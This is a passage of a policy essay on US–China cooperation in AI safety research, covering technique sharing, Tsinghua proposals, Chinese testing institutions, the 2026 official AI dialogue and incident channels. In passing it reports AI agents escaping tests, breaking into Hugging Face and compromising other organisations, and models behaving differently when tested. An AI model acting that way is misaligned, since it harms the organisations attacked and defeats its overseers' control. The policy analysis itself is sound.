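Training on the mixture of real and synthetic examples made the model 26 per cent safer than no safety training did, but 2.5 per cent worse at mathematics. Compared with training on 8,000 real examples, it made the model 8 per cent safer and 4.5 per cent better at mathematics. A negotiator could cite the same experiment to argue that adopting the technique sacrifices some capability, or that sharing it would make a rival's model more capable. The fairest baseline is probably what the rival's developers would do without the technique.

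The overall safety score gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it can rise even when more harmful requests succeed. The mixture beat the 8,000 real examples only because the model refused far fewer harmless requests; slightly more of the harmful ones succeeded. A company would be pleased with that result, but a government worried about biological weapons would not consider the model safer.

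Before using Sheehan's rule, the two countries would have to agree on which harms to count, which baseline to use and which abilities to test, since a mathematics score would not show whether a model had become better at hacking. They would also need to measure several models, because the effects vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that interpretability researchers have no standard way to evaluate their methods and use incompatible metrics, so agreeing on a standard would itself be a useful joint project.

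The developer of a technique will usually be the first to measure its effects, but has an interest in making it look good. For published techniques, CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could repeat the measurements on the same open-weight models and compare results. The owner of a secret technique has to weigh the benefits and risks before revealing it. An American agency could test such a technique on Chinese open-weight models to estimate directly how much Chinese developers would gain from it.

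Even an accurate ratio of 25 to 2 might not satisfy a government that cares mainly about staying ahead. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some capability scale and the best Chinese one scores 90. If American developers already use the technique and Chinese developers adopt it, the Chinese score rises by 2 per cent to 91.8. The American lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.2, a loss of almost a fifth. Ten such techniques would raise the Chinese score to about 110.

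If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents with each technique, the same ten techniques would also cut the accident rate by 94 per cent. Real scores do not combine so neatly, but the example shows why two officials could accept the same measurements and still disagree about what to share. An official who fears an uncontrolled Chinese system more than a capable one would share all ten techniques, while one who fears a capable system more might share none.

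### The case for keeping the work private

Amodei gives the most developed reason for protecting the American lead. Writing in 2025, he expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He wanted chip export controls to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, so that they could use part of it to get interpretability working before building more powerful AI. On this view, sharing research that strengthens Chinese models would leave safety researchers less time.

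Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold interpretability research. Amodei hopes it will give Anthropic a "unique advantage" in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. But he is not arguing for general secrecy. He also urges competitors and universities to do more interpretability research, and Anthropic staff helped write the openly published study of Qwen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* presents interpretability as a possible front-line defence against weaknesses in AI systems. A government that agreed might worry that published tools would help a rival find the same weaknesses.

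*On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of leading AI companies who say that some safety research already stays unpublished, partly because of concerns about public relations, or is published only after a long embargo. The essay accepts that companies should withhold some dual-use results, but calls for a better way to distinguish this from ordinary hoarding. A commenter on the essay believes that scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check, makes up a large share of companies' safety research and also helps capabilities, so companies probably do not want to publish it by default. If that is right, a promise to publish alignment research would either leave out much of the field or reveal a good deal of research that helps capabilities.

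*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* replies that companies could remove the details that matter for capabilities and, where this is impossible, accept a small disadvantage. It argues that the alternative, in which everyone develops alignment methods in secret, would be worse. But other researchers may be unable to reproduce a method with important details missing, in which case Chinese developers could not use it to make their models safer. The essay also counts interpretability tools among the methods that add little capability, but the results from Alibaba make this hard to accept as a general rule.

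A more radical solution is to publish nearly all research, so that nobody has to decide what counts as safety. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public as part of an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea partly because outside evaluators such as METR now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. The United States would lose any lead that depends on secret methods, however, so the US government would have little reason to accept full openness without a slowdown that it could verify.

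Bengio and colleagues write that sharing much of what researchers learn about safety serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is reasonable for studies that use published tools on public models, because both countries already have what they need to do such work. It seems too optimistic for new training methods, which can make a model both safer and more competitive.

Secrecy also becomes less effective as Chinese research improves. Alibaba published its dictionaries of features and explained how to use them in training, so an American company that hid similar basic methods would keep little from its rivals. Sheehan expects future safety breakthroughs could just as well come from China. If American laboratories kept their work secret until then, Chinese laboratories would have less reason to share theirs.

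## Chinese proposals and the institutions that could take part

Americans and Europeans have written most of the proposals for joint research on AI safety, but Chinese scholars have written some. The most specific come from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Scholars there mainly want regular contact between experts on testing and accidents. They do not ask for a fund or a shared laboratory.

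### What the Tsinghua scholars propose

Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, thinks a sweeping agreement on AI is unrealistic while the two governments trust each other so little. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, suggests starting with four narrow projects:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems;
- joint or parallel exercises in which experts work through a system failure or a misunderstanding;
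- talks on terminology and on ways of classifying risks;
- a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, especially when it is unclear who caused them.

Xiao worries mainly that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company malfunctioned and shut down part of an American payment network, American officials would have little time to decide whether China meant to do it. In a joint exercise, experts from both countries would work through such a case together. In a parallel exercise, the two teams would work separately and compare conclusions afterwards. This would reveal less about how each government makes decisions, but the teams would get no practice in talking to each other.

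Xiao (2026) added more detail in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a September article for the American magazine Foreign Policy. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. Each government would also name an agency as its contact point for AI emergencies. The two countries could draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither would carry out.

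Xiao argues that countries need each other's help, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai helped contain it. But the incident is better evidence for the value of open-weight models than for cooperation, because anyone can download Z.ai's models without asking the company or the Chinese government.

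Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, focuses on procedure. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he says the two governments should agree on which departments are responsible, which incidents they must report to each other, and how often officials and technical experts should meet. Elsewhere he lists the limited interpretability of large models among the two countries' shared problems, but he does not suggest a research project on it.

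Dong Ting, also at CISS, comes closest to proposing a shared research agenda. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) thinks the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, contrary to a common view. During the Cold War, seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections allowed the superpowers to limit their weapons without relying on each other's good intentions. Dong wants scientists to develop equivalent methods for AI now, while trust is scarce.

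Before a company releases a model, testers would check whether it can write code for cyberattacks, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people. After release, the system would keep tamper-resistant records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs could sometimes establish whether code written by a model does what it should. Third parties would run the safety tests in a way that others could repeat. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how to check a model without exposing its parameters or trade secrets.

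Much of this matches the verification research that Western authors want, so a Chinese partner may exist. But Dong is too optimistic about some of the technology. According to the article, cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data, but such proofs are still too slow for the largest models. The Cold War record is also less encouraging than Dong suggests, given the long dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Dong does accept that AI models change quickly and may behave differently when tested, and therefore wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

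None of the three scholars says who would pay. The two universities or think tanks involved could pay for meetings and exercises themselves, but developing and attacking verification tools would require substantial funding.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

CISS has run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, since October 2019. The two had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The dialogue continued through the two years after May 2024, when the governments held no official talks on AI. Xiao writes that experts in Track II dialogues have discussed loss of control over AI, AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and ways of building confidence.

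The dialogue's published results include project reports by each side and three reports on AI terminology. Terminology matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese standard for generative AI, for example, covers tests for bias and privacy violations, but also for political control over what a model writes. A Chinese laboratory and an American one could therefore both report that a model is 90 per cent safe and mean different things. Agreed definitions would make the difference clear without requiring either government to change what it tests.

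Western observers disagree about how far the two countries mean the same thing by AI safety. Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns about extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution, describing the safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". Joint work on terminology would be useful whichever view is right, because it would show where the two countries' concerns overlap.

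Some of the Chinese participants also speak publicly to American audiences. Dong and Lu Chuanying, who contributed to the CISS collection, took part in a January 2025 Brookings Institution webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The founder of the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, gave an opening speech. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Brookings held another discussion in October 2026, on practical steps for the official talks.

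After seven years, the dialogue has produced shared definitions and people who know each other, but no joint program. Better definitions would save such a program time at the start, but they would not lead either government to approve one.

### How far these views are official

The CISS scholars do not speak for the Chinese government. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects several Chinese experts' views, which it notes help shape debate in China but are not official policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical, finding that academics still debate AI governance intensely, while the government has become more cautious and seems to take little notice of many of these debates.

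Chinese officials have been less specific than the scholars. Before the May 2026 summit, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". In September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to maintain communication with the United States on AI, the state broadcaster CGTN reported (*China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI*, 2026). Maintaining communication is a much smaller commitment than testing models together.

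State media commentaries fall somewhere in between. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) under Zhong Sheng, a pen name it uses for its views on foreign affairs. The commentary calls on the two countries to advance AI development and governance together. South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* describes it as one of Beijing's clearest explanations of how AI fits into relations with Washington. According to the article, the commentary also argues that competition and cooperation should coexist and that nobody should divide AI into rival spheres of influence.

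A commentary of this kind shows that the party approves of the general idea but does not commit any ministry to a project. It also covers more than American proposals do. Knight, Singer, Castro and Sheehan want the two countries to cooperate on safety while they continue to compete over technology. Cooperation on AI "development" could include work that makes Chinese models more capable, which American chip controls are meant to hinder. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese opinion article from November, similarly lists scientific research and technical standards alongside AI safety and crisis communication. American negotiators would need to ask which research their Chinese counterparts have in mind.

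### Who the Chinese counterpart would be

The American and British institutes test models, work on standards and deal with foreign governments. In 2024 China had no single body that did all three, so researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked for government-linked Chinese institutions that did similar work. Their review, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommends five. China has since created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is also in the table.

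| Institution | Main function | Ties to the state | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Brings AI safety experts and institutions together | Close to government but outside it | Depends largely on its members |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Tests AI systems and advises on policy | Part of the industry ministry | Has evaluated AI since 2018; runs the Fangsheng test platform |
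| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Develops and tests AI | Government-backed | Runs the OpenCompass test platform; has built several safety tests |
| TC260 | Writes technical standards | Committee of the national standards body | Specifies what safety tests should cover |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Develops large models and hosts international meetings | Government-backed | Runs the FlagEval test platform |
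| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Studies AI policy and takes part in dialogues | University institute with well-connected leaders | Does policy research, not technical research |

CAICT is the closest match for CAISI, because both are government bodies that test AI models. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and violations of "public order and morality". It also tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. CAICT leads an alliance of Chinese AI companies, so it probably has considerable influence over the industry. IAPS suspects that companies take part in CAICT's tests partly to show customers good scores, which would give them little reason to submit models that might do badly.

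Shanghai AI Laboratory is better suited to research. One of its tests, SALAD-Bench, checks whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons or try to manipulate people. The laboratory also ran the study of 18 models that Knight and Singer consider a promising start. But IAPS found that its main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. Anything an American partner taught it about elicitation could therefore improve Chinese models. BAAI presents the same problem because it also develops advanced models, and IAPS recommends it only for international cooperation.

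IAPS also considered Peng Cheng Laboratory, which supplies computing power and has helped train advanced Chinese models. The lab's researchers have done some safety work, and its director has warned of severe AI accidents. IAPS still judged the lab a less suitable partner because of its close links to the Chinese military.

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a single organisation to approach. The Longterm Wiki dates its launch to February 2025. Eight months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had brought leading experts together but faced obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence. A foreign institute that wanted to run a test with CnAISDA would probably work with one of its members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

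Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialised safety groups know the most about advanced AI, but only governments can make policy and manage a national crisis. No Chinese candidate combines the technical skill of a leading AI company with the authority of a ministry, and neither does CAISI, so the sensible arrangement is probably several partnerships. CAISI and CAICT could compare test methods, American universities could do open research with Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua, and CnAISDA could help American institutions find the right partners.

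### What has changed since 2024

Chinese institutions now pay more attention to extreme risks than they did when IAPS wrote. In 2024 TC260 was preparing a national standard for testing generative AI. An early draft of the document it was based on had mentioned AI deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the standard left out such long-term risks. Issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) report that by September 2026 TC260 had issued version 3.0 of a broader AI safety framework, and China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks and loss of control. The framework is voluntary, but Geopolitechs describes its annual updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without new binding laws. TC260 may therefore matter more than its status as a standards committee suggests.

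Ding reported in *ChinAI #351* that CAICT launched a new round of safety evaluations in 2026. By the second quarter, CAICT had broadened its testing to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and was publishing the results. Ding considers the CAICT tests worth following closely (*ChinAI #365*). Agents are a promising subject for an exchange between CAICT and CAISI because both countries are still working out how to test them.

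American researchers also have more choice of partners outside the Chinese state. Concordia AI runs an independent model evaluation platform and released a second version in Shanghai in July 2026. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. The August update reported a severalfold rise in the platform's risk indices. These findings suggest that Chinese evaluators can publish unwelcome results, at least when no ministry is responsible for them.

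Among companies, ByteDance has also created a new safety department, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Public institutions lack experience with the newest models. Company staff could contribute it, but they would have to protect commercial secrets.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

By September 2026 China had also launched an international body for AI in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025, President Xi had again proposed the body to promote collaboration on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

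Research is not among WAICO's three purposes, but the organisation might commission some as part of its work on technical standards. A standard for safe AI agents, for instance, needs a reliable way to test them. WAICO could also publish tests developed elsewhere and help smaller countries use them. CISS scholar Zhou Bo says China's international work on AI focuses largely on the needs of developing countries, through open-source technology, infrastructure and training, but is also open to developed ones.

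WAICO would be a difficult host for a US–China program, and Singapore is a more plausible one. Xiao writes that some people in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to the American-led Pax Silica. Washington would be reluctant to fund research through an organisation it regards as a rival, just as Beijing would be reluctant to work through Pax Silica.

### Chinese objections to American terms

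Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods, red-teaming and incident reports, but only if they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" review frameworks that the United States defines alone. Lim Min Zhang of the Straits Times similarly writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) that Beijing wants an equal seat in setting AI standards.

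The two countries could meet this demand by designing tests together from the beginning. For example, each could contribute half the questions for a test of open-weight models, and both could run the full test. Reciprocal access would be harder to arrange because the strongest American models are closed.

Dong objects that American companies and officials use the language of safety to protect their industry. Dong argues that restrictions such as those Anthropic placed on the first release of Mythos follow geopolitical camps more closely than safety records, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" help to justify export controls. Mythos's hacking ability was a good reason for caution, and Dong accepts that such risks are real, so the argument is mainly about who decides which models are dangerous and who may use them. If both countries designed the tests, Chinese officials would have less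 reason to distrust the results, but Anthropic would still not have to give anyone access.

Chinese officials also object to the way some Americans describe the competition. In September 2026 Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei published an essay that presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. But the two sides agree more about the dangers of AI than about the competition. China's own regulator had just warned about loss of control, so the ministry can hardly dismiss every American warning as fearmongering.

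Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors have grown because the United States requires certain advanced chips to pass through its territory for testing before they go to China, according to a research centre at Fudan University. Xiao also reports that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. These fears complicate the idea of testing verification tools on Nvidia H200s. A joint team could reduce them by using both American and Chinese chips, or by starting with power meters, which do not depend on the chip.

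Xiao is also concerned that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry joining technical discussions will make later travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries, and asks both governments not to announce new sanctions just before a dialogue. Third-country meetings are easy to arrange, but Washington is much less likely to delay sanctions, since American officials regard them as a response to Chinese conduct and not as part of the talks.

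### American doubts about Chinese partners

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that Beijing would negotiate honestly. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Dong would answer that verification makes good faith unnecessary. This works once reliable tools exist, but a partner acting in bad faith could learn how to defeat them while helping to build them. Xiao, however, says that the kind of pressure McGuire recommends prevents technical cooperation, so each side would be waiting for the other to change its behaviour first.

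The leading Chinese candidates also depend on the state. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes Chinese industry, and might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a major company. Chinese officials can raise a similar concern about CAISI, given its ties to the White House. If both bodies ran the same test on the same open-weight model, each would catch a false score by the other. Independence matters much more for private tests and unreleased models, because one side would have to trust the other's results.

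Politics may also affect what Chinese institutions count as safe. IAPS cautions that bodies linked to the party-state may have a different idea of misinformation or public order from institutes in democratic countries. An American institute would not want to help improve a test of whether a model criticises the Communist Party. It could avoid this by choosing individual tests instead of adopting a whole Chinese platform. The two governments can agree on whether a model can break into a computer network, although the methods of testing this are more sensitive.

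Concerns about military ties are the hardest to resolve. IAPS examined institutions one by one and excluded Peng Cheng Laboratory, so some screening is possible. But nobody outside China can be sure what a civilian laboratory will later pass on to the armed forces. American partners could limit the damage by working only on material they would be willing to publish. This would suit research on open-weight models but rule out joint work on the most dangerous capabilities.

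## The 2026 government dialogue and the case for working in parallel

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, after a gap of more than two years. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and American officials expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Neither government has announced joint research.

Sheehan argues that the United States and China can make AI safer without joint research. Each country would improve its own safety work and share selected practices with the other. This is much closer to what the governments have discussed than a joint laboratory or fund would be.

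### From Geneva to New York

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 never led to a second round. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch writes that recent engagement between the two countries has produced little except frustration, but that they should still build channels for when AI risks become harder to ignore.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. A Fudan University commentary credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less certain what the new channels would achieve.

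By July the governments were planning AI talks for the autumn. Asia Times (2026) expected them to cover the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless.

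Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was the first only in the new series. The ministry said it was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

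The trade talks allowed the two governments to discuss AI through an established channel with senior officials. But the same round covered tariffs and new councils on trade and investment, and the people who negotiate those subjects do not design tests for AI models. A treasury secretary can agree to compare the two countries' testing methods, but specialists would have to carry out the comparison. Neither government has publicly assigned that work to CAISI, CAICT or any other technical body.

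According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent wanted the two sides to discuss protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and the use of AI by criminals or other non-state groups. He held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. On this view, companies would prevent accidents and governments would deal with those that cross borders, which leaves no obvious place for a government research program.

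### What the September texts contain

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI while officials worked on the dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi urged safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The White House then published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for all AI, however capable.

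The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use this term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government, however, continued to write "AI". The difference has little practical effect, but it shows that a joint announcement can hide disagreement even about vocabulary.

The table compares these texts with later statements by Bessent and with two reports from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

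| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting after September | By November | In November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |
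| Joint research, a research budget or a named technical body | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The incident channel is the best-supported result because Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms it in much the same terms as the White House. The evidence for the exchange of testing methods is an American official's description of what he expected to happen.

An exchange of views on "risks and benefits" could include research but does not have to. The reference to benefits may matter more to Beijing than to Washington. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That description, like the People's Daily commentary on AI development, suggests that Beijing is interested in more than safety.

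CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. An AI working group could later ask scientists to study a question.

### What would make the incident channel work

Neither government has explained which incidents should trigger an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

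Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the channel requires the two countries to recognise that they are both vulnerable, but does not require them to trust each other first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects substantive results only after trust develops.

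Sun is probably right about simple warnings, because a government can check some of them itself. If American officials warn that an agent is attacking a certain kind of server, Chinese engineers can inspect their own servers without relying on American good faith. Trust matters more when a warning makes a claim about motive. If the officials add that the attack was an accident, the engineers may find nothing on the servers that confirms or refutes that claim.

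The events of summer 2026 show why incidents are hard to classify. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund. Bessent's September description covered incidents that could threaten national security. Depending on how strictly that description is read, these cases might have produced no alerts or several in a few months.

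Researchers could measure this disagreement before a crisis. Suppose an American and a Chinese team each study the same 50 past incidents and mark the ten that they think deserve an alert. If only five incidents appear on both lists, the teams agree about 40 of the 50 cases, because most are minor. But each side would not warn the other about half the events that the other considers serious. The teams could discuss the ten disputed cases, revise their definitions and try again with new incidents. This joint research would be inexpensive and immediately useful, and it could rely entirely on public records.

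The history of US–China hotlines gives reason for caution. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the AI channel would be easy to achieve but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively.

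Harjani also points out that the plan leaves out companies. AI developers often learn of an incident before their government does, and the government cannot pass on a warning until it hears from them. A useful channel would therefore need reporting rules inside each country, as well as officials willing to answer when the other side calls.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent gave the most specific official description of what the dialogue might cover. He said in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to discuss how to keep people in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned that the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

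Bessent did not specify how detailed a comparison of best practices would be. It could range from exchanging public guidelines, which would add little to what each side can already read, to explaining how testers get a model to reveal dangerous abilities, which would raise all the problems of sharing elicitation methods.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV (2026) reported that he offered to expand cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture. Two days later, a China Daily editorial supported more dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology.

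Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks. Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. He later told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology.

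Bessent described a more definite result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military operations. Xinhua reports only Xi's general call for human control, not a specific military commitment.

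Such a promise would be hard to check. An officer who approves an AI system's plan after two seconds is involved in the decision, but may not have exercised any real judgement. Researchers could study how much time and information a person needs to overrule a system, and what records would show that the person had enough of both. Military secrecy would make joint work on real weapons almost impossible, but the two countries could run experiments using simulated civilian emergencies.

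It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue due in November. Bessent had said before the summit that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's later remarks describe a dialogue session or an exchange of testing methods. Five days after the summit, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) still listed the next dialogue as planned for November.

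The caption accompanied an article by Gilad Abiri, who suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would go further than comparing practices. Trump's opposition to strong regulation is an obstacle, although his administration already reviews advanced models before release under a system that the German Marshall Fund article calls voluntary in name only. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

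### Sheehan's case for "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan published his proposal in July 2026, before the dialogue began. He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, but that each country has its own reasons to prevent AI disasters. He therefore expects the most important decisions to be domestic. In his view, American officials should require good testing whatever China does, because it protects Americans, and Chinese officials should reason the same way about their own country.

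Contact between the two countries would support this work by helping each side learn better methods and giving each a clearer idea of what the other is doing. Sheehan proposes limited exchanges about new threats and how to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Governments could handle the more sensitive subjects and Track II dialogues the rest. Testers might discuss, for example, how to find out whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade a human operator's control.

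Sheehan believes each country can learn from the other. American researchers have more experience with technical work on the safety of advanced AI. Chinese officials have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing, with standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how the system operates, though he does not want the United States to copy Chinese controls on speech.

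That experience is relevant to practical questions, such as how often a developer should repeat a test after updating a model. It is less helpful for judging catastrophic risks, because China's early AI rules focused on controlling online information.

The proposal also depends on distinguishing trust in a government's intentions from confidence in its understanding. Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has really thought about the problem. It does not prove that they will act, but it gives American officials better evidence of what they might do.

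A simple calculation shows how much such evidence could be worth:

chance the claim is true = (p × a) ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the probability that American officials assign to the claim before the conversation, a is the probability that a country doing the work would answer convincingly, and b is the probability that a country not doing it would. If p is 50 per cent, a is 90 per cent and b is 30 per cent, a convincing answer raises their probability for the claim to 75 per cent.

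If Chinese diplomats have rehearsed good answers, b might rise to 60 per cent, and the same conversation would then raise the chance only to 60 per cent. This supports sending people who do the testing, because they can ask follow-up questions whose answers are hard to rehearse. The mismatch between experts and diplomats at Geneva therefore affected how much the meeting could reveal, as well as its mood.

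### What parallel work can deliver

Discussing methods can improve testing without giving either country access to the other's models. An American tester might explain why ten failed attempts are not enough to rule out an ability, and a Chinese laboratory could then run more attempts on its own models. The public could benefit even if the laboratory did not send the results to Washington.

Parallel work is also more likely to survive a political crisis. When the exchanges between the nuclear weapons laboratories ended in 1999, unfinished joint projects were left without partners. If the AI dialogue collapsed, CAISI and Chinese testers could keep using what they had learned. Each country could pay for the work through existing domestic programs, so neither legislature would have to approve money for a rival.

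Better information may also make the competition less dangerous. Sheehan worries that officials who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing ahead recklessly, and use this to justify cutting corners themselves. Regular contact could correct that assumption when it is false, but might increase the pressure to race if it showed that the other side really was being reckless.

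But self-interest will not always produce enough safety work. Suppose a test costs a country 10 units and prevents 6 units of expected harm at home and another 6 abroad. Neither country would run the test alone, because it would lose 4 units by doing so. If both ran it, each would spend 10 units and avoid 12 units of harm, leaving each better off by 2.

Sheehan's approach works for tests that are worthwhile even if the other country does nothing. For tests like the one in this example, each government needs some assurance that the other will also pay. The scientists who met in Venice had this kind of problem in mind when they called AI safety a global public good. They wanted common funds, while Sheehan treats binding commitments as a bonus that may come later.

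### What parallel work cannot deliver

Supporters of joint work, such as Dong and the Oxford-led team, have a stronger case on verification, because separate national programs are poorly suited to producing methods that both governments trust.

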